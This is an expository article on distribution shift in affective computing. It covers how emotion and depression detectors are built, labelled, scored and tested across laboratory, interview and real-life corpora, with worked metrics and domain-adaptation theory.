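# Distribution shift between laboratory, interview and real-life recordings in affective computing

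## Detectors of emotion and mood, and the recordings they learn from

Affective computing is the branch of computer science concerned with inferring a person's emotion, mood or mental disorder from recordings of the voice, face or body. A detector is a trained model that takes in such a recording and outputs an emotion, a mood score or a probability of a disorder. Proposed uses include screening for depression and monitoring patients between appointments. Researchers train detectors on a corpus, which is a collection of labelled recordings made under one protocol, usually in a laboratory or a clinical interview. Prospective users would apply the detectors to other recordings, such as phone calls or video chats from home. Any difference between the data a detector was trained on and the data it is used on is a distribution shift, and many detectors lose accuracy when one occurs.

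Work on detecting emotion from the voice assumes that emotion alters bodily arousal and muscle tension, and that these alter the sound of the voice (Eyben, Scherer and colleagues, 2016, *The Geneva Minimalistic Acoustic Parameter Set (GeMAPS)*). *AVEC 2019 Workshop and Challenge* (Ringeval, Cummins and colleagues, 2019) summarises earlier work on depression, which found lower pitch, a narrower pitch range, slower speech, a lowered gaze and weaker, shorter smiles. These are differences between group averages, and they can be modest. In *The Androids Corpus* (Tao, Esposito and Vinciarelli, 2023), Italian speakers with depression took 52.9 seconds on average to read a short fable aloud, and those without depression took 47.4, with a standard deviation of about ten seconds in each group. Reading time alone would misclassify many people, so detectors combine many cues.

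### One interview, from sound to decision

The ANDROIDS corpus, by Tao and colleagues, comes with a simple detector whose steps are typical. The input is an interview about everyday life that lasts just under four minutes on average. The researchers first cut out the interviewer's turns, which leaves about 190 seconds of the participant's own speech. Software then divides this speech into windows 25 milliseconds long, with a new window starting every 10 milliseconds, which gives about 19,000 windows per person. For each window, it computes 16 measurements of the sound, such as its energy, and the rate at which each is changing, for a total of 32 numbers.

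The detector then groups the windows into segments of 128. Each segment lasts about 1.3 seconds and overlaps the next by half. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), a small neural network that processes a sequence in order, labels each segment "depression" or "control". One interview produces around 300 labels, and the person is assigned the most common one. This detector was right for 83.9% of the interviews. A simpler one, which averages all the windows into a single list of 32 numbers and feeds it to a linear classifier, was right for 73.3%. The two detectors differ in the classifier as well as in the averaging, so we can't tell from the gap how much the order of the sounds contributes.

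Other detectors work in a similar way but use different segments and outputs. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, use whole utterances as segments, with a median of 80 per interview. They find the participant's speech with diarization software, which works out who is speaking when, and assume that whoever talks longest is the participant. Nobody checked those assignments by hand. Their network combines the utterances into one description of the person, estimates the answers to eight questionnaire items and adds them up to get a severity score. A cut-off turns that score into a yes or no.

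### What a detector measures

Until about a decade ago, most detectors of emotion in speech relied on acoustic features that experts had designed by hand. Pitch is how high the voice sounds, which software estimates from the fundamental frequency, the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate. Jitter is the small variation in length from one vibration to the next, and shimmer is the same kind of variation in strength. Loudness estimates how strong the sound seems to a listener, allowing for the ear being more sensitive to some frequencies than others. Other features describe how energy spreads across frequencies or how long voiced stretches last.

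The best-known standard collection is eGeMAPS, the extended version of the parameter set of Eyben and colleagues. It takes 25 such measurements moment by moment and summarises them over a stretch of speech (by their averages and relative variability, for instance) into 88 numbers. Rival sets have more than 6,000. Eyben and colleagues kept theirs small partly because a model with thousands of inputs and few speakers tends to fit the peculiarities of its training corpus. In tests within five corpora, the 88 numbers did slightly better than the largest set at telling high from low arousal (how activated a person is), at 79.7% against 78.0%, and slightly worse on valence (how pleasant the feeling is), at 66.4% against 67.2%. Eyben and colleagues left for later work the question of whether the small set also carries over better to a new corpus.

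A speech embedding is a list of numbers that a large pretrained model assigns to a stretch of audio. It replaces the expert's list with a learned one. An early variant among the baselines of Ringeval and colleagues turned four seconds of sound into a picture of its frequencies and fed it to a network trained to recognise objects in photographs. The network returned up to 4,096 numbers. Later models such as wav2vec 2.0 learn from speech itself, by filling in masked stretches of unlabelled recordings. The numbers in an embedding have no names like "pitch", so it is hard to tell which property of the sound led to a given score.

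Detectors can also use the words spoken. Speech recognition produces a transcript, and a language model turns each utterance into a text embedding. In interviews, the words can matter more than the sound or video. The detector of Tang and colleagues scored 0.746 for agreement with the questionnaire from text alone, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and 0.762 from text, sound and video together. Sound alone scored 0.002 and video alone 0.016. These scores apply only to one design, which averages the sound over each utterance and so discards most of its variation over time. The ANDROIDS detector does well on its own corpus without using words.

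For the face, the usual features are action units. Each represents the movement of a particular facial muscle or muscle group, such as the one that pulls up the corners of the mouth. The free program OpenFace estimates the strength of 17 action units in every video frame, along with the direction of the head and gaze.

### Laboratory, interview and daily life

The setting in which a person is recorded determines much of what a detector can pick up. In the purest laboratory case, the speakers are actors. For the Berlin corpus EMO-DB, which Eyben and colleagues describe, ten professional actors spoke ten emotionally neutral German sentences in each of seven emotional states. Twenty listeners judged the recordings, and most studies use only the 494 utterances whose emotion at least 80% of listeners identified correctly and that at least 60% found natural. This selection removes ambiguous utterances,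 which are common in ordinary speech.

Laboratories also record people doing set tasks rather than acting. *A Comprehensive Review of Datasets for Clinical Mental Health AI Systems* (2025) lists counting, passage reading, picture description and storytelling among the common tasks. The speaker talks to a screen or a microphone at an experimenter's request, and the equipment is often excellent. In *MODMA dataset* (2020), Cai, Gao and colleagues describe recording Chinese speakers in a soundproof room, about 20 centimetres from a studio microphone.

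In an interview the participant talks to someone, usually about their own life and often about symptoms. The interviewer chooses the topics, and may be a clinician, a researcher or an animated character on a screen. Recording equipment varies. MODMA, which includes an 18-question interview as well as reading and picture tasks, was recorded with a studio microphone. Tao and colleagues used a laptop microphone in the mental health centres where their patients were being treated.

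Daily-life recordings, strictly defined, capture speech that would have taken place anyway, with whomever the person happened to be talking to, on the device at hand. Few public corpora meet this definition. SEWA, which Ringeval and colleagues used for their emotion task, comes close. Pairs of friends or relatives talked over video chat, at home or at work, on their own webcams and microphones, but the researchers set the topic, an advertisement for a water tap, and limited the chat to three minutes. Vera-am-Mittag, another of the corpora in Eyben and colleagues' tests, contains speech from 47 guests on a German talk show. The guests were unscripted and did not know that scientists would later study their speech, but they were talking to a host in a television studio. The phrase "in the wild" does not reliably indicate daily-life recordings, since Ringeval and colleagues apply it to SEWA's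 webcam recordings, and Tao and colleagues to interviews in a clinic.

### Where the labels come from

A detector learns to reproduce its labels, which come from four main sources. In acted recordings, an utterance is labelled angry because the actor was told to sound angry. For spontaneous emotion, researchers usually rely on outside raters. Five or six native speakers traced the arousal, valence and liking they perceived in each SEWA chat, and a weighted average of their traces became the label. Such a label records how a person comes across, which may differ from what the person feels.

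On the PHQ-8, a self-report questionnaire for depression, people rate how often they have had each of eight symptoms over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). The total ranges from 0 to 24, and the usual threshold for screening is 10 or more. Ringeval and colleagues caution that two people who give the same rating may not be in the same state, a weakness of all self-report. The score also covers two weeks of symptoms but is used to label a recording that lasts minutes.

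Clinicians provide the remaining labels. Some score severity on the Hamilton scale, a list of symptoms that the clinician rates after talking to the patient. Others make a diagnosis, often with a structured interview whose fixed questions follow the official criteria. Tao and colleagues prefer psychiatrists' diagnoses because questionnaires have several known biases. Even among corpora labelled by diagnosis, "depressed" can mean different things. The 64 patients in ANDROIDS include 15 with bipolar disorder, whereas Cai and colleagues recruited only patients who met the criteria for major depression, and excluded controls with a personal or family history of mental disorder. A detector trained on such a sharp contrast gets no examples of people with a few mild symptoms, who are common in the general population.

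Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) reviewed 25 studies of depression detection from speech in *Diagnostic accuracy of deep learning using speech samples in depression*, and found corpora labelled with the PHQ-8, the nine-item PHQ-9, the Beck inventory (another questionnaire) or the Hamilton scale. They list MODMA under the PHQ-9, although its patients were selected through a psychiatrist's diagnosis and a structured interview, and the questionnaire only set a minimum score.

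### The standard interview corpora

Sixteen of those 25 studies used DAIC-WOZ, a corpus that grew out of the collection Gratch, Artstein and colleagues (2014) introduced in *The Distress Analysis Interview Corpus of human and computer interviews*. Its extended version, E-DAIC, is now the standard corpus for depression. E-DAIC holds 275 interviews in English, about 73 hours, with adults in the United States. The researchers recruited them from the general public and veterans through online advertisements and flyers. Participants filled in the PHQ-8 and then talked to Ellie, an animated interviewer on a screen.

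*SimSensei Kiosk* (DeVault, Artstein and colleagues, 2014) describes how Ellie works. In the early "Wizard of Oz" version, two hidden operators controlled her. One chose her words from a fixed list of 191 utterances, and the other chose her gestures. The list included 87 questions, such as "what are you like when you don't get enough sleep?", and many listening responses, such as "uh huh". The later version runs by itself for 15 to 25 minutes. It understands much less, so it no longer expresses surprise, and it uses how long the person has spoken to decide when to ask for more.

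*Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) reports that hidden operators ran 189 of the interviews and the automatic Ellie ran 86. (The number of participants with a PHQ-8 score of 10 or more is also 86, but the two groups are not the same.) The official split has 163 people for training, 56 for development and 56 for testing. All 56 test interviews are automatic, while the training and development sets mix both versions, so even the standard test involves a small change of setting.

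Three other corpora recur in the research:

- **ANDROIDS** has 118 Italian speakers, 64 of them with a psychiatrist's diagnosis of a depressive condition, reading aloud and answering an interviewer on a laptop microphone.
- **CMDC** consists of semi-structured interviews in Chinese, intended for preliminary screening for depression.
- **MODMA** has audio of 52 Chinese speakers, 23 of them with diagnosed depression, recorded in a soundproof room.

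### How to read a score

Ishikawa and Duke (2026), in *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, tested a detector on all 275 people in E-DAIC. It combines transcript embeddings with a depression probability from a large language model that has read the interview. Its decisions fall into four cells:

| | Detector: depressed | Detector: not depressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
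| PHQ-8 of 10 or more | 54 | 32 | 86 |
| PHQ-8 below 10 | 34 | 155 | 189 |

Plain accuracy is the share of correct decisions, (54 + 155) / 275, or 76%. A program that answered "not depressed" every time would score 69%. Unweighted accuracy, also called unweighted average recall, corrects for the unequal class sizes by averaging the share found in each class. The detector finds 54 of the 86 depressed people (63%) and 155 of the 189 others (82%), which averages to 72%, compared with 50% for the program that always answers "not depressed".

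Macro-F1 also accounts for false alarms. For each class, precision is the share of the detector's predictions of that class that are correct, recall is the share of true cases it finds, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. For "depressed", precision is 54/88 and recall is 54/86, so F1 is 0.621. For "not depressed", F1 is 0.824. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, 0.723, while the constant answer scores 0.407.

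All these figures depend on the cut-off between yes and no, but the AUC does not. The AUC is the chance that the detector gives a random depressed person a higher score than a random person without depression, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The two kinds of measure can disagree. The detector in the table has an AUC of 0.768. The language model's probability alone ranks people better, with an AUC of 0.825, but its decisions are worse, with a macro-F1 of 0.686.

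When the output is a severity score or a continuous trace of emotion, the usual measure is the concordance correlation coefficient:

CCC = 2ρσ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²)

Here ρ is the ordinary correlation between predictions and labels, σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations, and μ₁ and μ₂ are their means. A CCC of 1 means that the predictions equal the labels. Unlike ordinary correlation, the CCC falls when every prediction is off by the same amount. The predictions of Tang and colleagues have a correlation of 0.78 with the true PHQ-8 scores and a standard deviation of 5.5, compared with 6.4 for the true scores. If the means were equal, the CCC would be about 0.77. Adding five points to every prediction would then lower the CCC to 0.57 without changing the correlation.

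### Keeping people apart

These scores mean little unless the detector is tested on people it was not trained on. *Audio Frequency-Time Dual Domain Evaluation on Depression Diagnosis* (2025) reports that MODMA has 29 recordings from each of 52 speakers, 1,508 in all. A random split would put nearly every speaker in both the training and test sets, so a detector could score well by matching a voice to its label from the training data. A subject-disjoint split prevents this by keeping all of a person's recordings in one set or the other. Tao and colleagues divide their speakers into five groups and test on each in turn. Ishikawa and Duke test on one person at a time and train on the remaining 274.

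Both are in-corpus tests, in which the held-out recordings come from the same corpus as the training recordings. The people are new, but the recording protocol, style of questioning and labelling method stay the same. A cross-corpus test, on a collection that someone else recorded, usually changes all three.

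## What theory says a change of recording does to a detector

A distribution shift is a difference in the joint distribution p(x,y) between the source data, on which researchers train the detector, and the target data, on which it has to work. Here x is what the detector receives, such as the 88 eGeMAPS numbers for one interview, and y is the label, such as "depressed" or "not depressed". The joint distribution gives the probability of every combination of x and y. Statistical theory has separate names for the different changes in this distribution that come with a new corpus.

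The joint distribution factors in two ways:

p(x,y) = p(y|x) p(x) = p(x|y) p(y)

Here p(x) describes how common each kind of recording is, and p(y) how common each label is. The conditional probability p(y|x) is the chance of a label given a recording, which a detector tries to estimate. The distribution p(x|y) describes how people with a given label sound.

### Covariate, prior and concept shift

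Researchers long used these terms inconsistently. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) collected the conflicting definitions and proposed a standard set.

Covariate shift is a change in p(x) while p(y|x) stays the same. A change of microphone is a typical cause. Suppose a tenth of the speakers in the source data used a phone and the rest a studio microphone, while everyone in the target data uses a phone. Muffled recordings become far more common, but a given muffled recording is as likely as before to come from a depressed person. The detector may lose accuracy because it learned from few such recordings. A microphone that never occurred in the source data can reduce accuracy more. If it raises the measured loudness of every voice, a loudness that used to suggest a healthy speaker may now come from a depressed one, so p(y|x) has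 changed too.

Prior shift is a change in p(y) while p(x|y) stays the same. It occurs when a detector trained in a clinic, where perhaps half the people have depression, is used to screen the general public, where depressed people sound the same but are much rarer.

Concept shift is a change in p(y|x), so that the same recording goes with a different label. For example, an interviewer who asks about sleep and mood may get long answers from people with many symptoms to describe, and short ones from everyone else. In a chat with a friend, the longest turns may come from whoever is in good spirits. A detector that had learned to treat long answers as a sign of depression would then mistake good spirits for depression in the chat.

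This example is invented, but the timing of a conversation is a real cue. *Identifying Mood Episodes Using Dialogue Features from Clinical Interviews* (2019) reports that mood measurably affects the interaction between patients with bipolar disorder and their clinicians. Earlier research found that the clinician's voice also changes with the patient's mood. Part of the cue therefore comes from the clinician and might be missing with a different conversation partner.

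A new way of labelling can cause a concept shift even if the recordings stay the same. In the German trial in *Do Depressive Facial Patterns Transfer Across Cultures and Contexts?* (Sadeghi, Richer and colleagues, 2026), 255 people have both a diagnosis from a structured clinical interview and a PHQ-8 score. The two don't match for 51 of them: 31 people without a diagnosis scored 10 or more, and 20 people with one scored below 10. A detector that reproduced the diagnoses perfectly would be wrong about 20% of the same people if the labels came from the questionnaire. Some of the mismatches may be due to timing, since participants filled in the PHQ-8 remotely before they came to the laboratory. With the PHQ-9 and the same cut-off, there are 20 mismatches.

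Moreno-Torres and colleagues add a causal condition, reserving "covariate shift" for problems in which x causes y and "prior shift" for problems in which y causes x, such as medical diagnosis, where the disease causes the symptoms. Affective computing has both kinds of problem. Depression alters the voice, so the label causes the recording, but when outside raters listen to a recording and mark how aroused the speaker seems, the recording causes the label. The same raters would presumably give the same sound a similar mark in any corpus, so the assumption that p(y|x) stays constant is easier to defend for rated emotion than for depression. Several of the definitions that Moreno-Torres and colleagues quote omit the causal condition and sort shifts only by which distribution changes.

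Real corpora rarely differ in just one respect. Gideon, McInnis and Mower Provost (2019), in *Barking up the Right Tree*, describe IEMOCAP, a laboratory corpus of emotional speech, and PRIORI Emotion, which consists of cell phone calls. The laboratory recordings have 16,000 samples per second and the calls have 8,000, which limits the calls to frequencies below 4 kHz, so p(x) differs. The labels differ too:

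| Valence | IEMOCAP (laboratory) | PRIORI Emotion (phone calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 47% | 32% |
| Middle | 24% | 55% |
| High | 29% | 13% |

The valence ratings run from 1 to 5 in the laboratory corpus and from 1 to 9 in the calls, so "low" may not mean quite the same thing in both. That would be a concept shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought that p(x) and p(y|x) seldom change together, and considered such cases impossible to solve at the time. In affective computing, it is probably normal for both to change.

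### Ranking failures and threshold failures

A shift can change the order in which a detector's scores rank people, or move the scores relative to the cut-off. Take six speakers, three healthy and three depressed, and a detector that calls anyone with a score above 0 depressed:

| | Healthy | Depressed | AUC | Accuracy with cut-off 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original device | −3, −2, −1 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 100% |
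| New device, all scores up by 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 5, 6, 7 | 1 | 50% |
| New setting, scores reordered | −3, 1, 2 | −2, −1, 3 | 0.56 | 33% |

On the new device, every depressed speaker still scores higher than every healthy one, so the AUC stays at 1. But all six scores are now above 0, so the detector classifies everyone as depressed. This is a threshold failure, and raising the cut-off to 4 would restore perfect accuracy. Recalibration methods make this kind of correction. In the reordered case, no cut-off classifies more than four of the six speakers correctly. Fixing this ranking failure requires a different detector or different features.

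A macro-F1 score far below what the AUC would suggest is a sign of threshold failure. The new-device example has an AUC of 1.00 and a macro-F1 of 0.33, and Sadeghi and colleagues measured the same values in one transfer test on at most 13 people. A cut-off can also be badly placed without a change of corpus. For the language model that Ishikawa and Duke ran on E-DAIC, the cut-off that gave the best macro-F1 on the training participants was about 0.15, well below the usual 0.5.

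The AUC stays the same on the new device only because everyone's score rises by the same amount. Suppose six more speakers, with the same original scores, stay on the old device. Some healthy speakers on the new device score as high as depressed speakers on the old one, and the AUC for all twelve falls to 0.875. If all the healthy speakers used the new device and all the depressed speakers used the old one, both groups would score 1, 2 and 3, and the AUC would be 0.5. A constant offset is therefore much less harmful than one that varies from person to person, as it would if people recorded themselves on their own phones.

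Prior shift leaves the ranking alone but changes what a positive result means. Consider a detector with a sensitivity of 0.80 (it finds 80% of depressed people) and a specificity of 0.80 (it clears 80% of the others), and test 1,000 people:

| | 50% depressed | 5% depressed |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed people flagged | 400 of 500 | 40 of 50 |
| Others flagged | 100 of 500 | 190 of 950 |
| Share of positive results that are correct | 80% | 17% |
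| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.80 | 0.58 |

Ishikawa and Duke cite a World Health Organization estimate that 5.7% of adults have depression, so the 5% column is close to the general population. Most of the people flagged at that prevalence would not be depressed. At 50% prevalence, the odds that a flagged person is depressed are 4 to 1. By Bayes' rule, lowering the prevalence to 5% divides those odds by 19, which makes them 4 to 19, a probability of 17%.

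In the last row, the same detector, with the same sensitivity and specificity, loses 0.22 of macro-F1 because the proportion of depressed people changed. Depressed people make up 54% of the speakers in ANDROIDS and 31% in E-DAIC, so a similar effect could explain part of any difference in macro-F1 between those corpora. The calculation assumes that depressed people in the general public sound like those in the clinic. Those in the general public probably have milder symptoms on average, in which case the sensitivity would drop as well.

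### An upper limit on the loss

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a yes-or-no detector can do on target data. It holds for every detector h in a chosen class of models, such as all linear classifiers:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S,T) + λ

The target error ε_T(h) is the share of wrong decisions on target data. The source error ε_S(h) is the same share on source data, and a test on new people from the same corpus estimates it.

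The divergence d(S,T) measures how much the two sets of recordings differ, relative to the chosen class of models. Two models from the class may disagree with each other at different rates on source and target data. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two rates across all pairs of models, so it ranges from 0 to 2. It needs no labels, because it compares models only with one another.

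The last term, λ, is the error of the best single model for both data sets. It is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any model in the class achieves.

The proof compares the detector h with the best joint model, h*. If h is wrong on a target recording, either h* is wrong there too or the two disagree, so the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus their rate of disagreement on target data. By the definition of d, that rate is at most their rate of disagreement on source data plus ½d. Whenever they disagree on a source recording, one of them must be wrong, so their rate of disagreement on source data is at most the sum of their source errors. Together, these bounds show that the target error of h is at most its source error plus ½d plus λ, where λ is the sum of the source and target errors of h*.

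For example, with a source error of 0.10, a divergence of 0.4 and a λ of 0.05, the target error is at most 0.35. With a divergence of 2, the limit exceeds 1, so it rules out no possible error rate.

Calculating λ requires labelled target recordings, because it depends on the target error of candidate models. Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough labelled target recordings to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a source detector. In their experiments, which classified product reviews as positive or negative, they treated λ as negligible because words of praise and complaint mean much the same thing whatever the product.

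That assumption is riskier for depression. Suppose that answer length is the detector's only input, that half the people in each setting are depressed, and that long answers always indicate depression in interviews and health in chats. Any rule that is right in one setting is wrong in the other, so λ is 1. Adding a feature that reveals the setting, such as who asks the questions, would reduce λ by letting a single model apply a different rule in each. But it would also make the two data sets easier to tell apart, which can raise the divergence.

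Researchers also have to estimate the divergence from a limited number of recordings, which adds a fourth term to the limit:

4 √[(2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m]

Here m is the number of unlabelled examples from each data set, and δ is the accepted probability that the limit fails. The VC dimension, v, measures how flexible the class of models is. For linear classifiers, it is the number of inputs plus one. With the 88 eGeMAPS inputs, 275 people in each corpus (the size of E-DAIC) and a δ of 5%, this term alone is about 8, although an error can't exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take more than four million people per corpus.

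The limit is therefore no use for certifying a detector. Ben-David and colleagues say that even their review data, with at least 5,000 unlabelled texts for each type of product, was far too small to give meaningful numbers. The limit is useful for identifying what the loss depends on, and for showing that a low source error and a small divergence are not enough if λ is large.

### Measuring the distance between two corpora

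Finding the divergence exactly is impractical for most classes of models, so researchers use substitutes. A popular one is the proxy A-distance, which Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, calculate as follows. They pool recordings or other examples from both data sets, discard the original labels, and mark each source example 0 and each target example 1. They train a classifier on part of the pool to tell the two apart, and measure its error e on the rest. The distance is

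proxy A-distance = 2(1 − 2e)

If the classifier is wrong about 5% of the held-out recordings, the distance is 2(1 − 0.10) = 1.8, close to the maximum of 2. If it is wrong half the time, it is guessing, and the distance is 0. (Adversarial training, the method that Ganin and colleagues introduced, uses such a classifier during training to push a network towards features that don't reveal where a recording came from.)

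Three details can distort the result when the corpora are small. The first is unequal size. If the 275 speakers of E-DAIC are pooled with the 52 of MODMA, a classifier that assigns every speaker to E-DAIC is wrong about only 16% of them, and the formula gives a distance of 1.36 even though the classifier has learned nothing. Averaging the error rates of the two corpora avoids this, because such a classifier then has an error of 50%. The second is a split that puts the same speakers in both the training and test sets, which can make even two halves of one corpus, with different speakers in each, seem far apart. The third is the choice of classifier. Ganin and colleagues use either a linear model or a neural network, and a more flexible classifier may find differences that a simpler one misses, so distances are comparable only if they come from the same classifier and features.

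The proxy A-distance also has no natural threshold below which two corpora count as similar. *The Data Representativeness Criterion* (2020) makes this objection to it and many other measures, and proposes a way to set thresholds. A small value does not guarantee a limit on the target error either. Ben-David and colleagues note that such a limit requires an upper bound on the divergence in their theorem, and the error of a trained classifier gives only a lower bound.

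The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) requires no classifier. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define it as the largest difference in average value that any function from a chosen family can produce between two distributions. Suppose the family contained only pitch and loudness. The MMD would be the difference in average pitch or in average loudness, whichever was greater. Gretton and colleagues use a much richer family of smooth functions, for which the answer reduces to a formula about pairs of recordings:

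MMD² = E[k(s,s′)] + E[k(t,t′)] − 2E[k(s,t)]

Here s and s′ are independent random recordings from the source data, t and t′ are independent random recordings from the target data, and E is the average over such pairs. The kernel k scores how similar two recordings are. The Gaussian kernel, for instance, gives 1 for identical recordings and falls towards 0 as their features move apart. If the average similarity is 0.6 within each dataset and 0.2 between them, MMD² is 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8. If recordings are as similar between datasets as within them, MMD² is 0.

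With a Gaussian kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. With other kernels, it can be zero even when they differ. A polynomial kernel of degree two, for example, can't distinguish distributions that have the same mean and variance but differ in how often extreme values occur. Estimates also vary from sample to sample, and the unbiased estimate of MMD² can be negative. Gretton and colleagues therefore developed tests of whether a measured value is larger than chance would produce. A significant result shows that the corpora differ, as expected for recordings from a soundproof room and a phone call, but doesn't show that a detector will fail.

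### Why distance and loss can come apart

Some evidence suggests that classifiers make more errors when their training data are further from their test data. Ben-David and colleagues trained sentiment classifiers on reviews of other types of product and tested them on clothing reviews. Error was higher when the training product type was further from clothing by a classifier-based measure. But the reviews were all in one language and from one website, with one definition of a positive review.

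A large distance can be harmless if the corpora differ in ways that the detector ignores. If every target recording had a faint electrical hum, a classifier that picked up the hum would separate the corpora perfectly, giving a proxy A-distance of 2, but a detector that relies only on the length of pauses would work as well as before. Similarly, almost any classifier with access to the words could separate Italian interviews from English ones, so the distance would be near its maximum regardless of how well the signs of depression carried over.

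Mitra, Shriberg and colleagues (2015), in *Cross-corpus depression prediction from speech*, trained models on German speech and applied them to conversations between clinicians and patients, recorded when the patients were admitted to hospital for suicide risk and again at discharge. The corpora differed in language, context, speakers and recording conditions, but some of the models' scores still correlated with the patients' ratings on the Hamilton depression scale. Correlation is evidence about how well the scores rank patients, but it doesn't show that a cut-off chosen on the German data would have worked in the hospital.

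Reducing the distance also does not reliably go with better transfer. *Semi-supervised representation learning via dual autoencoders for domain adaptation* (2019) tested a method of learning new features on four collections of texts and images, and reported satisfactory results on all of them. The proxy A-distance between source and target rose on one collection and fell on another. On the other two, it rose for some tasks and fell for others.

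The reverse case, in which a detector fails even though the distance is zero, is more dangerous. Moreno-Torres and colleagues illustrate concept shift with a single feature whose values cluster around −2 and 2. Its distribution, p(x), is the same in the source and target data, so the proxy A-distance and the MMD are both zero. In the source data, almost every positive value has the label 1 and almost every negative value has the label 0, so a cut-off at 0 is nearly always right. In the target data, the label 1 belongs to values between about −2 and 2, which include half of each cluster, so the same cut-off is right only half the time.

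No measure based on unlabelled recordings alone can exclude this. Tasche (2023) points out that joint distributions with the same p(x) cannot be told apart by observing only x. Estimating how common each class is in the target data therefore requires an assumption, typically that the shift is either a covariate shift or a prior shift.

The choice of explanation can greatly change the estimate of how many people are depressed. Suppose the detector with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80 flagged 50% of people in its original corpus, where half were depressed. On a new telephone service, it flags 65% of callers. If only p(y) has changed, 75% of the callers are depressed. If the phone line raises everyone's score, the share of depressed callers may still be half, and the extra positive results are mostly errors. The flagged percentage is the same in both cases, so finding out which explanation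 is right requires labels for some of the callers.

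## Emotion detectors tested on a second corpus

The most direct way to measure how much a distribution shift lowers a detector's performance is to train the detector on one labelled corpus and score it on another, which is called a cross-corpus test.

A transfer score is hard to interpret alone. Suppose a detector trained on corpus A is right for 80% of new speakers from A and 60% of speakers from corpus B. Part of the 20-point gap may arise because the emotions in B are harder for any detector to recognise. A second detector, trained and tested on B, gives a rough estimate of that part. If it scores 75%, the difficulty of B accounts for about 5 points and the change of training corpus for the other 15.

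Those 15 points rarely have a single cause, because two corpora usually differ in setting, language, recording device and labelling method at once. Researchers can choose corpora that share a language, but hardly any two differ only in setting.

### Early comparisons

Batliner, Fischer and colleagues ran into the problem in *Desperately Seeking Emotions* (2000), while trying to make an automatic telephone service detect when a caller was becoming irritated, so that it could hand the call to a person. They collected neutral and angry German speech from three sources: an experienced actor who imagined that the system was malfunctioning, less experienced speakers who read neutral and angry sentences aloud, and volunteers who tried to book appointments with what they believed was a computer, while a hidden operator gave unhelpful replies from a fixed script. One volunteer, told that four in the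 morning was not possible, politely explained that he was free from eight, but he called the system a "snore-bag" when it gave the same reply again later.

Recognition was best for the actor, worse for the readers and worst for the volunteers. *Recognition of Emotion in a Realistic Dialogue Scenario* (Huber, Batliner and colleagues, 2000) reports 86% accuracy for acted speech and 66% for the appointment dialogues, both with speakers who were not in the training data. The 66% may overstate the detector's accuracy, since it comes from one test group of five speakers. When the researchers repeated the test on eight sets of speakers, with a simpler set of features, accuracy ranged from 46% to 66% and averaged 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

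The group trained a separate detector for each setting, so the decline shows that anger was harder to detect in the dialogues, not that a detector failed to transfer from one corpus to the other. Batliner and colleagues suggest a reason: someone reading a fixed sentence can express anger only through tone of voice, while an annoyed user can also swear, rephrase or repeat a request. The labelling also differed. The actor's speech counted as angry because the actor had been told to sound angry, while a volunteer's turn counted as emotional if annotators noticed something unusual in the delivery, such as pauses between words. The dialogues also involved no real customers, only volunteers pretending to need appointments.

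Large-scale cross-corpus testing followed in 2010, using six corpora in Danish, English and German. Schuller, Vlasenko and colleagues (2015) summarise the work in *Cross-Corpus Acoustic Emotion Recognition*. The tests combined training and test corpora in 23 ways and varied the emotions and the scaling of the features, giving 1,820 results. On three test corpora of acted or deliberately induced emotion, the average results were well above chance. For the easiest pairs of emotions in the Danish corpus, the error was about 20%. On the fourth test corpus, SmartKom, which contains unscripted German speech from people using a computer system, the detectors did only slightly better than chance.

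Language can't be the whole explanation, because acted speech transferred to some extent between the three languages, and one of the training corpora for SmartKom was German, as SmartKom is. SmartKom is also noisy, and its annotators could see the speakers as well as hear them, so some of its labels may describe emotions that can't be heard.

Each corpus also had its own list of emotions. To compare the corpora, Schuller and colleagues sorted every emotion into high or low arousal and positive or negative valence. "Neutral" counted as low arousal in the Danish corpus but as high arousal in an English one, where neutral speakers seemed livelier. In a corpus of speech under stress, "medium stress" counted as positive. These decisions may suit each corpus, but a detector that has learned one corpus's rule scores worse under a different one.

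### Four English corpora

Milner, Jalal and colleagues (2022), in *A Cross-Corpus Study on Speech Emotion Recognition*, used only English speech from adults, which removed two of the usual differences between corpora. Two of their corpora, eNTERFACE and RAVDESS, contain acted utterances. In IEMOCAP, which they class as elicited, pairs of actors follow a script or improvise a scene. MOSEI consists of YouTube videos by more than 1,000 speakers, with emotion labels from crowd workers.

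They trained the same type of network on each corpus to recognise happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, disgust and fear. Their main score is unweighted accuracy, with each emotion treated as a yes-or-no question, so guessing gives 50%. The figures in brackets are the losses compared with a detector trained on the test corpus itself:

| Trained on | Tested on eNTERFACE (acted) | Tested on RAVDESS (acted) | Tested on IEMOCAP (elicited) | Tested on MOSEI (natural) |
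|---|---|---|---|---|
| eNTERFACE | 92.0 | 54.5 (−20.5) | 56.2 (−7.9) | 48.5 (−4.3) |
| RAVDESS | 54.4 (−37.6) | 75.0 | 56.3 (−7.8) | 49.4 (−3.4) |
| IEMOCAP | 51.2 (−40.8) | 56.2 (−18.8) | 64.1 | 49.4 (−3.4) |
| MOSEI | 61.2 (−30.8) | 52.0 (−23.0) | 54.4 (−9.7) | 52.8 |

Performance drops least on natural speech, but only because even the detector trained on MOSEI barely beats guessing there. MOSEI's labels may also suit this kind of network less well, because a segment can carry several emotions at once, whereas each acted utterance has one.

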